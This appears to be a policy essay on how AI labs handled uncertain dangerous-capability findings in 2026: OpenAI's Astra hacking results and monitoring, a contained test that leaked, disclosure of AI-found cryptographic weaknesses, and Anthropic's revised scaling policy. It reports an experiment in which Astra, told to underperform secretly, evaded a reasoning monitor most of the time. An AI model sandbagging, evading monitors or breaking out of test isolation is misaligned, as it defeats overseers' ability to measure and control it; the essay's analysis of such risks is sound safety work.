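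Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers as part of its testing procedure. The company later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. But evaluators can't measure a model's full capabilities while safeguards are blocking it. During such a test, isolation and monitoring have to contain the model, and in July they failed.

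OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It then checked each kind of work before letting that work resume. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

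OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" finding on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day, along with tighter controls on Astra's weights, tools and network access. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet those controls, while work that met them continued.

OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools. It describes detectors that check the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. In the most serious cases, staff get an alert and have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work. Even an unclear alarm therefore leads to a pause, which is sensible when the pause may last only an hour. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, about 20% as much as the work it covers.

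People could easily credit all of OpenAI's precautions that summer to the Astra result, but the company's own account separates many of them.

| Precaution | What led to it |
|---|---|
| Halt to running code and using internet tools in research systems | The Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in some training | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools | The Astra result |
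| Pause on Astra work that did not meet the new controls | The Astra result |
| Hold on the largest training run until 28 August | Probably both |
| Limited hacking abilities at release | The Astra result |

The cause of the two-week pause is the hardest to determine. When OpenAI first described the pause on 18 August, it gave both the incident and Astra as reasons for its new approach. On 1 September it wrote more specifically that it had paused the training after the incident to make its systems more secure. A spokesperson also told Fortune that everything had been "paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. A test result alone might not have led OpenAI to stop any training for two weeks.

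### The follow-up tests

OpenAI already had one very high score for Astra but didn't fully trust it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to attack 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. In one task, however, Astra failed to attack the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites this as a sign that contamination had inflated the score.

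The company then built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, and wrote far less text. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These were better evidence of its ability than the perfect score, since it couldn't have memorised them.

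Experts at OpenAI also asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened (built to resist attack). They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra started with an ordinary user's access and gained full control within 12 hours.

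OpenAI concluded from these results by 1 September that Astra was Critical, but an outside test was less clear. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", or to new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The expert tests OpenAI described covered only two products. The testers may have used different standards for "hardened". OpenAI also let Astra direct up to 64 helper agents, which may have raised its performance.

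The finding was a judgement, but it was based on much better evidence than OpenAI had in early August. A lab that waited for proof that Astra could attack *many* systems would probably still have been waiting in September.

Future models may be harder to assess. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and to hide what it was doing. A monitor that read only Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that its scores on real tests were too low, but it does weaken any argument that a model is safe because it failed a test.

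### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

On 7 August OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical. If it had assumed Astra was Critical because it could not rule that out, the framework would have required it to halt all development of the model. OpenAI stopped only the work that didn't meet its new controls.

This response is consistent with the framework's text, mostly because the text requires little. OpenAI published a list of new controls on the day it announced the result, and that might have been enough to end a halt immediately. It could also reasonably say that it was showing the extreme caution the framework calls for when a model is likely, but not confirmed, to reach Critical. By the time it confirmed the Critical level, it had decided that its safeguards were good enough for release, so it never had to admit that it was developing a Critical model without adequate safeguards.

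OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was less useful for the problem that had caused harm. It set rules for what OpenAI must do once a model reaches a threshold, but the Hugging Face incident involved models that the company had not classed as Critical, in a test that was supposed to be isolated. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", with safeguards throughout training.

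### What OpenAI reversed

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. The restart came three weeks after the Astra result and four days before the company confirmed that the model was Critical. The company was holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September. The decision to restart depended on better protection, since the evidence about the model's abilities had become more worrying.

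OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, but with most of its ability to write attacks blocked. Defenders use working examples of attacks to find out how serious a flaw is. On a test of writing such examples, the public version completed 2.4% of the tasks, while Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders, completed 92%. Daybreak Blue was at first available only to a small group. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted, and planned to adjust them as it learned more.

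The evidence for these safeguards was fairly good. In one set of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies tried to get past the full set of safeguards and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found some itself, helped by access to the model's hidden reasoning, and added defences against them. It also tested whether the two models would attack a tempting decoy instead of doing a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

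### Information or safeguards?

A lab that delays or restricts a model can use the time to learn more about the danger or to protect against it. The three cases differ most in how much the labs learned.

| | Opus 4 | Mythos Preview | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was in doubt | Ability to help make weapons | Harm from hacking | Ability to hack hardened systems |
| Time from the announcement to a public release | None | Nine weeks, for a related model | Four weeks |
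| What the lab learned | Too little to decide | Patching is much slower than finding flaws | The model was Critical, in OpenAI's judgement |
| What it gained in protection | Biology filters and stronger security | Hacking filters and many repaired flaws | Monitoring, isolation and hacking filters |
| What it later relaxed | Nothing, as far as is known | Access to related models | Most of the training pauses, and some limits on defenders |

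OpenAI got a usable answer in 25 days because it could run real attacks on isolated software. Anthropic still lacked one for biology nine months after it released Opus 4. Stopping completely while waiting for evidence is therefore much easier to justify in cybersecurity. With a biological risk, a lab could easily wait a year and learn little more, so releasing the model with filters, as Anthropic did, makes more sense if the filters work.

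Better safeguards were the more consistent result. Anthropic did not settle the question about Opus 4, but it gained filters and security controls it could improve for later models. In the other two cases, the labs widened access or resumed training once they had better protection, even though neither had evidence that its model was harmless. The option value calculated earlier covers only what a lab gains by learning, but these labs also used the time to make a bad outcome less likely.

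The companies also chose to publicise these three cases, and they supplied most of the evidence about them. A lab that got an unclear result and carried on as normal would have little reason to tell anyone, so the cases probably make labs look more careful than they usually are.

### Did any precaution prove unnecessary?

No lab has shown that any of these precautions was unnecessary. OpenAI's follow-up tests supported its original worry about Astra. Anthropic's biology filters for Opus 4 may have been unnecessary, but the Massachusetts trial was too small to show this.

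OpenAI also treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, because the model passed three of the four relevant tests, and two of those three may now be too easy to be useful. Astra passed one of the three only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. It answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the 80% mark, and refused many others because of its safety training. Counting the refusals as correct raised its score to 90%. This method keeps refusals from hiding a model's ability, but it also makes the test less able to rule out a dangerous capability as models refuse more questions. OpenAI says further laboratory trials may change its conclusion. It could get a better answer sooner by running the test on a version of Astra without the safety training, as it already does for its Critical biology tests.

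The two-week training pause is the most debatable of OpenAI's precautions. Anthropic told Axios in August that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI found that its customer safeguards would have stopped the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that a less disruptive fix might have been enough for ordinary training. But OpenAI had also discovered that its test environments could leak and that it might not notice for a week. The pause only delayed training, and it guarded against another break-in at someone else's company, which OpenAI could not have undone.

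## Should a lab announce a finding it is not yet sure of?

A lab that withholds an unclear result can still publish it later, but once it has published, it can correct the result without being able to make people forget it. In December 2026 Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, posted a warning about a secret weakness in encryption and told readers, "Do not ignore this." According to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Prince then softened this to advice to follow the official guidelines. The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* still published breathless stories.

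The earlier reasoning about irreversible steps supports silence only while the lab expects to learn more and would lose little by waiting. The second condition may not hold, because silence can also do permanent harm. The law rarely decides the question, since an unclear test result usually isn't an incident that a lab must report.

### A secret weakness in encryption

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that would take an attacker without the key too long to solve in practice. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics but did not immediately threaten the public. They also said the findings did not affect the post-quantum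 standards, newer methods that the US standards body NIST has approved to withstand future quantum computers.

The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected methods, explain how they had found the weaknesses or give exact dates. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Both planned to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that outsiders still can't tell whether the weaknesses defeat any method completely or only make it less secure than experts had believed.

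The joint statement was partly meant to calm people. Three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the US government's most sensitive networks, had told the operators of those networks to speed up the switch immediately because of discoveries by AI companies. On the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that these seemingly mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By Saturday a US official was assuring the public that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people didn't need to hoard food.

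### What silence costs

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's advisory, which warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Switching to a better encryption method next year won't protect a message that a spy copies today, so each week a lab delays its announcement may permanently expose more messages. The number depends partly on how soon someone hostile finds the same weakness, which the lab can't know. But two companies found these weaknesses separately within months, so a third could probably find them too.

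Silence also leaves defenders less time to prepare for stronger models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the two labs and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. If a lab waits a month to announce a new danger, a hospital loses a month it could have used to replace its old equipment.

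A lab that tries to keep a finding quiet may not succeed, as Anthropic found in November with a different result. It concerned lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, and Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. According to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson then wrote on 25 November that the labs were almost certainly sitting on cryptographic bombshells, and speculation spread. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* adds that company employees had been dropping hints in vague social media posts.

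On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a scrambled code made from the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how someone used two AI models to guess titles until one matched the code, by 7:10 on Monday morning, almost eleven hours before Anthropic explained the work. Until then, the public had an alarming title and no account from Anthropic of what it meant. The company then said that the new attack was much slower than existing ones for the key sizes people use.

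The leak did little lasting damage because the result was harmless in practice. A more serious finding could have made those hours much worse. A lab should therefore write its public explanation before it briefs the first outsider, even if it hopes not to need the explanation for months.

### What an early warning can achieve

A warning can be useful even if it leaves out most of the facts. Mowshowitz records that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December, the day after the NSA's advisory, that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used encryption method. Most people had much less to do, and *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) told users to keep their software up to date. An early warning is easiest to justify when people can act on the danger while the lab is still studying it.

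Publishing also lets outsiders check the lab's work. When Anthropic released its lattice papers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of well-known cryptographers, published its own assessment, which found that the proposed attack would take more computation than known attacks. The outside assessment was more reassuring than Anthropic's word alone.

Some findings are much easier to check than others. In July, Anthropic had published two other attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could verify the attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The other result was a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. A computer can check a proof of such a result, but human experts often have to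 check that the theorem means what people think it does. An unclear finding about biological weapons is even harder to check, because outsiders need access to the model and possibly a laboratory.

An announcement may also push rivals to test their own models, or to pause if they have agreed to, and it can build trust. OpenAI cited transparency as its reason for announcing that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. If a lab has a record of reporting unclear results, people have more reason to believe that its silence about the next model means it found nothing. One announcement isn't enough, since a lab can easily publish one worrying result and withhold the next.

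### How a warning can backfire

The NSA's advisory didn't identify the weakness, but it listed the methods organisations should look for in their systems. Much of today's encryption uses either RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or elliptic curves, which rely on a different problem. The list included common 256-bit curves, such as P-256, but not two larger curves or RSA. Valsorda, who maintains cryptography software, concluded the same day that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026).

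Valsorda also inferred that the attack works on ordinary computers, because the NSA did not mention a breakthrough in building quantum ones. Neither the government nor the labs have confirmed any of this. Still, by 5 December, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) described the rumours as having gone from vague to specific.

This problem is hard to avoid, because defenders need to know what to replace and attackers can read the same advice. Even if a hostile government learns only that a weakness exists, it has a reason to pay people to search for it. Anyone with enough skill can find a mathematical flaw. Attackers who read about Astra in August learned that such a model existed, but they couldn't use it because OpenAI kept the weights to itself. OpenAI therefore had less to fear from an early announcement than the labs did with the cryptographic weaknesses.

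False alarms are another risk. More than half the flags from the imperfect test in our example were wrong, so people might stop listening to a lab that announced every one. But in December people took the NSA's warning very seriously, even though the lattice result had turned out two days earlier to be no practical threat. The bigger problem was that they confused the two findings, as Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

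Soghoian also worried that panicking organisations might rush through an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and take down important systems. If the warning later proved exaggerated, nobody could recover the money spent or undo the failures.

A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises the model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. OpenAI faced similar suspicion in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse and then published it about nine months later.

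Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, called the encryption rumours irresponsible and described the subject as partly "AI fearmongering". This was a fair response to the lattice result, which would need a kind of quantum computer that doesn't exist. But the next day the NSA confirmed that AI companies had also found weaknesses in encryption already in use. Readers who had learned to dismiss such warnings as marketing would have been wrong to dismiss a warning about those weaknesses.

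Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. The review group tried to keep people calm by putting up a website that listed its members and promised a statement, but at first people took the group's existence as a sign of disaster. Knodel's advice makes sense for a finding like the lattice result, where waiting another day would have harmed nobody. It's less convincing for a weakness that already exposes messages to anyone who finds it.

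### What to reveal and what to withhold

A lab can decide separately whether to reveal that it has a concern, how strong its evidence is, what the capability is, and how it got the result. Labs made quite different choices in four cases from 2026.

| Finding | Is there a concern? | How strong is the evidence? | What is the capability? | How did the lab get the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, August | Yes | "Cannot rule out", with no scores | Attacking well-defended systems | Withheld |
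| Faster AI research at Anthropic, November | Yes | METR's estimate, with much of the evidence redacted | Faster improvement of AI models | Redacted where it could help other developers |
| Lattice papers, November | Yes, but only for the long term | Published proofs | A theoretical attack on two standards | Published in the main papers |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, December | Yes | No immediate threat, with no details | Weakening some current encryption | Withheld |

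Methods are usually the most dangerous part to publish, because they save an attacker the work of discovery. A lab can often reveal much more about how strong its evidence is. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 30% probability that Astra was Critical, or a 70% one. If OpenAI had given a probability, attackers would have gained very little, but readers would have had a much better idea of how worried to be.

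OpenAI made its Astra announcement the day after it reached its conclusion. This left little time to gather better evidence, but it also reduced the risk that the news would leak first. The company made clear that its results were preliminary, so it could still revise its conclusion. It could also have given a date for its next update, since people had to wait 25 days for a better answer.

Evidence is harder to separate from methods when a lab measures how fast its own research is improving. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's November assessment because that evidence could help other developers speed up too. This concern is serious because a faster race would make it harder for every lab to wait for better evidence.

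The redacted forecasts for future models were particularly relevant because Anthropic based its announcement about the AI-research threshold partly on what it expected from those models. The company could probably have published a rough range for the speed-up it expected without explaining how to achieve it. Without that range, outsiders can't compare the forecast with what happens next.

If the public can't see the evidence, a reviewer who can should at least report whether the missing parts matter. METR (2026) did something like this in an earlier review of the sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, and METR commented on both the argument and the redactions. This check was weaker for Anthropic's wider risk report in February. *METR's Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence,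 including a staff survey, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving it out was appropriate.

METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. A reader who saw only a summary of the answers would have had trouble spotting these problems.

### Telling some people first

A lab can also disclose a finding in stages, first to a government, then to the organisations that have to fix the problem, and finally to the public, with the methods left out. At each stage more people can prepare, but more people can also misuse or leak what they know. If further tests show early on that the finding was wrong, the lab can stop before the public hears about it, an option it would lose by announcing the finding to everyone at once.

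The labs followed roughly this order with the cryptographic weaknesses. They told the US government first, Prince said that Cloudflare had received a briefing, and eight large technology companies publicly backed the NSA's advice before Anthropic and OpenAI described their own part in the discovery. The second stage is difficult with a flaw like this because nobody can repair the mathematics for everyone, as a browser's maker can when it fixes a bug. A huge number of organisations have to replace the methods they use, and it's impossible to brief them all in secret.

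Secrecy also prevents the experts who could correct rumours from doing so. Soghoian understood that the people who knew the details had promised not to reveal them, and risked losing access to further information if they did. NIST's statement of 3 December named no algorithms, and its reassurance seemed to be about the lattice papers rather than the secret findings. CyberScoop describes how speculation grew more dire in the absence of details. On 4 December an internet prankster claimed that someone had proved a sweeping result about quantum computers, and Mark Chen of OpenAI had to deny it publicly.

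The government a lab tells first may have its own reasons for keeping the finding secret. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses and had been exploiting them. Soghoian offers no evidence that it had, and only people with access to classified information could say. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. In this case the NSA did issue a warning, and British officials separately confirmed that the discovery was real. A lab that briefs more than one government depends less on any single agency's willingness to warn people, but runs a greater risk of a leak.

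Outsiders also can't judge whether the labs moved fast enough. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but are withholding the exact dates of discovery. The dates would probably help an attacker much less than the methods. Publishing the dates later, once the most important systems have switched, would let people check how long each stage took.

Not every finding needs to be disclosed in stages. Anthropic described its July attacks on HAWK and the simplified AES openly because neither affected any system in use, as *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains. OpenAI also announced its doubts about Astra without first holding a long series of private briefings. Nobody had to replace anything before the news came out, so secrecy would have done little for the public.

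### Why a firm might go quiet before a release

A lab's reasons for silence may have nothing to do with safety. Buhai's 2025 model, in which an AI developer chooses between cheap patches and expensive pivots, also lets the firm control how often it publishes information. The firm privately knows its technical and reputational state, which changes partly at random. The public sees only occasional, imperfect measurements:

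published signal = true state + random error

The firm sets the average rate at which these signals appear, from zero to some maximum, and a higher rate costs more. Everyone can see the current rate, so they know when the firm has stopped publishing. Buyers adopt the product once the public's estimate of the firm's state is high enough. In the model, the firm can be one of two hidden types, which may earn different profits but whose states change in the same way.

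The public's estimate moves predictably between publications, and each new signal makes it jump up or down. Near a tipping point, where a small change in beliefs could alter what happens next, the firm can prevent these jumps by publishing nothing for a short time and then making its upgrade. Buhai shows that this is the firm's best policy if the cost of controlling the rate of publication is low enough. The silence doesn't alarm anyone, because the firm announced the rule for it in advance.

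The model makes three predictions that researchers could test using release notes, safety reports and similar documents.

- Before a major release, a firm publishes fewer performance and safety results, and they vary less. Both measures then jump at the release.
- Published performance settles at two distinct levels, one after patches and another after pivots, instead of rising smoothly.
- A firm's debts don't affect when it releases easily reversed patches, though they may affect the timing of pivots.

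Astra doesn't fit the first prediction well. OpenAI published news about the model's dangers three times in the four weeks before releasing it. One release can't refute a prediction about how firms usually behave, and OpenAI may have published fewer results of other kinds. But the case suggests that a company can have good reasons to talk more about danger just before a launch, such as preparing customers for restrictions.

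Buhai's model is about reputation and profit, so a lab can't use it to decide how long it ought to stay silent. The firm in the model loses nothing if a hospital gets a warning too late. The firm also controls when signals appear but not which ones, while a real lab can publish its impressive coding scores and withhold a worrying biology result. Real labs also seldom announce that they have stopped reporting on danger, so when a lab publishes nothing for a month, outsiders can't tell whether it found anything.

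A lab could publish the results of its dangerous-capability tests on fixed dates, so that nobody would read anything into the silence between reports. This would work well for routine results but not for urgent ones, such as weaknesses in encryption. The lab would have to publish those early, and everyone would know from the timing alone that it had found something serious.

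## Should a lab bind itself in advance or keep its discretion?

A lab that publishes its test results on fixed dates gives up control over timing so that people can trust it isn't hiding bad results when it says nothing. It could also bind itself on larger decisions, for example by promising years ahead to pause if it can't make a model safe. The argument for keeping options open seems to count against such promises, because a lab that has already decided what to do can't use what it learns later.

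But that reasoning assumes that whoever holds an option also pays for using it badly. The lab in our example counts harm to other people in full, while a real lab earns money from a release and strangers suffer most of the damage from an attack. Suppose the lab counts only half the harm. Publishing the weights now then looks worth

2 × (10 − 0.15 × 25) = 12.5

Waiting to learn the truth still looks worth 8.5, but the lab counts only part of the harm, so publishing looks worth more and it publishes. With all the harm included, publishing is worth only 5, so waiting is better. The lab makes this mistake whenever it counts less than about 77% of the harm. If it counts less than 20%, it will publish even a model that it knows is dangerous.

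### Why the best promise may not be the best action

A promise to wait could prevent this, but only if the lab keeps it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why governments struggle to keep sensible promises. In one of their examples, a government wants to discourage people from building houses on a flood plain by announcing that it will never build flood defences there. But once there are houses, its best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build, and the government has to pay for the defences. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but not the best one to follow when the time comes.

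A lab's promise to wait has the same weakness. The promise may attract careful researchers, reassure customers and persuade politicians to hold off on new laws. Suppose this trust is worth 5 to the lab that counts half the harm. If the lab promises to wait and keeps its promise, it gets 8.5 + 5 = 13.5, which is better than the 12.5 it gets from never promising. But if it publishes after winning that trust, it gets 17.5. It will therefore keep its promise only if it would lose more than 4 by breaking it, perhaps through resignations or departing customers. If people expect the lab to break its promise, they won't trust it, and it will publish and get 12.5.

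Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government breaks one. They also wanted rules to be slow to change, and suggested that new ones might take effect only after two years. Anthropic's promise to pause was neither simple nor slow to change.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

In its first safety policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's interest in such policies, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

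The promise to pause always had exceptions. GovAI notes that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this to cover less careful rivals. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. It did so on 24 February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains the general promise to pause.

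| | Before February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its close rivals have strong protections that it can't yet match |
| Future safeguards | Required levels, with the highest largely undefined | A roadmap of public goals that the company grades itself on |
| Reports | On a model's capabilities and safeguards | On overall risk, every three to six months, including some models in internal use |
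| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | A full public review, required only for a highly capable model whose report has significant redactions |

GovAI describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals did less. It now promises weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, including the biology filters it first used on Claude Opus 4.

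Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards it would soon need were beyond any single company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

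Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, gives a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the expected security ready by then without a pause, perhaps of years, which he thought would be a bad idea if other companies carried on.

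### The case against dropping the promise

Many people had believed the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Odysseus. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had once rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger replied that the conditions were clear, but that this did not mean they would never change. The two claims do differ, but the distinction would have reassured few people who joined Anthropic because of the policy.

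Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that staff had shown poor judgement in presenting the commitments as much more ironclad than they were. Anthropic had therefore gained some of the trust that comes with a binding promise without being bound. People will probably trust the next such promise less, whether it comes from Anthropic or another lab.

Critics also fear that Anthropic's staff will now feel less pressure to finish safeguards on time. Mowshowitz expects public goals to be a much weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop. Even Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its filters against biological misuse so robust without something much like the old policy. The filters needed work from many departments that had other priorities.

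Karnofsky thinks most of that pressure came from a public goal that the company's leaders supported, rather than from the threat of a pause. If so, the roadmap should work about as well. Anthropic met its goal for finding flaws in its own filters in October 2026, which is a little evidence for this. But that goal was meant to be achievable, and the old promise mattered most for safeguards that might not be achievable.

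The third worry, raised by GovAI, is that rivals will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones. Eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one, and many had used it as their model. A company that wanted to pause would also find it harder to argue that others might follow.

The criticism grew when Anthropic went public. On 18 November 2026, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatories and that the listing raised over $81 billion. With that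 much money at stake, a reputation for safety is very valuable to the company, whether or not the reputation is deserved.

The statement doesn't identify the pledges it refers to. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length, but it fits an earlier change better. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Opus 4 under stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company recorded the change in its policy and argued that the few employees who might manage such a theft made little difference to the risk. Even if that is true, the standard didn't bind Anthropic tightly, because the company could rewrite it a week before having to meet it.

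### A trigger that nobody can measure

Karnofsky's best argument is that the old promise was already failing to bind Anthropic. The people who decided whether a model had crossed a threshold worked for the company that would have to stop if it had. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he is an employee, which may bias his judgment.

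In our example, a model flagged by the imperfect test has a 44% chance of being dangerous. A lab that has promised to pause "if the model is dangerous" can truthfully say that the model probably isn't and carry on, and nobody outside could show that the lab had broken its promise. The lab gains more from this reading when the penalty for crossing the threshold is larger, so harsher penalties can lead to less honest reports.

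GovAI's researchers were rather negative about the change at first and became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for rivals when the time came, or drop it openly. The second would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its models added, so GovAI preferred the third. Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Most of the remaining dispute is about how severe the consequences should be for Anthropic for having made the promise.

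The argument about measurement counts against promises to pause when a model reaches a vaguely defined ability, but it is weaker against promises tied to something outsiders can see, such as whether a lab has completed a particular test. In 2024, Anthropic began relying less on tests specified in advance because they could miss new risks or raise needless alarms. That is a serious problem for a rule meant to last for years, but a much smaller one for a rule that covers a single model over the next two months.

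### Pausing without a promise

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, though no threshold required it to. OpenAI's training pauses in the summer of 2026 also went beyond what its framework clearly required.

These cases complicate both sides' arguments. Karnofsky had written that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Mowshowitz had promised to admit a mistake if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks might not count as an extended period, but the episode shows that a lab can choose caution without a rule.

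When a lab delays a model voluntarily, its rivals learn little about what it will do with the next one. That matters in our example because each lab would wait only if it was at least 81% sure that its rival would too. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He may well be sincere, but the decision would depend on what a few people believe, which a rival can't verify.

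### Designs between a rule and discretion

A lab could promise that whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability, it will take no irreversible step for, say, 60 days. This **default pause with a deadline** would stop the lab from treating an unclear result as permission to continue. Because the deadline would also limit the delay from a false alarm, staff would be under less pressure to declare a model safe.

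A short pause is also easier to enforce. If benefits and harms build up evenly over time, even our lab that counts only half the harm would choose to wait, provided it could learn the truth within about half a period. Only longer pauses would require a strong incentive for the lab to keep its word.

None of the three frameworks described earlier contains this rule. The closest is Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, which applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. A lab can let any deadline pass without running a useful test, so the pause should end with a published decision and the evidence for it, rather than an automatic right to proceed.

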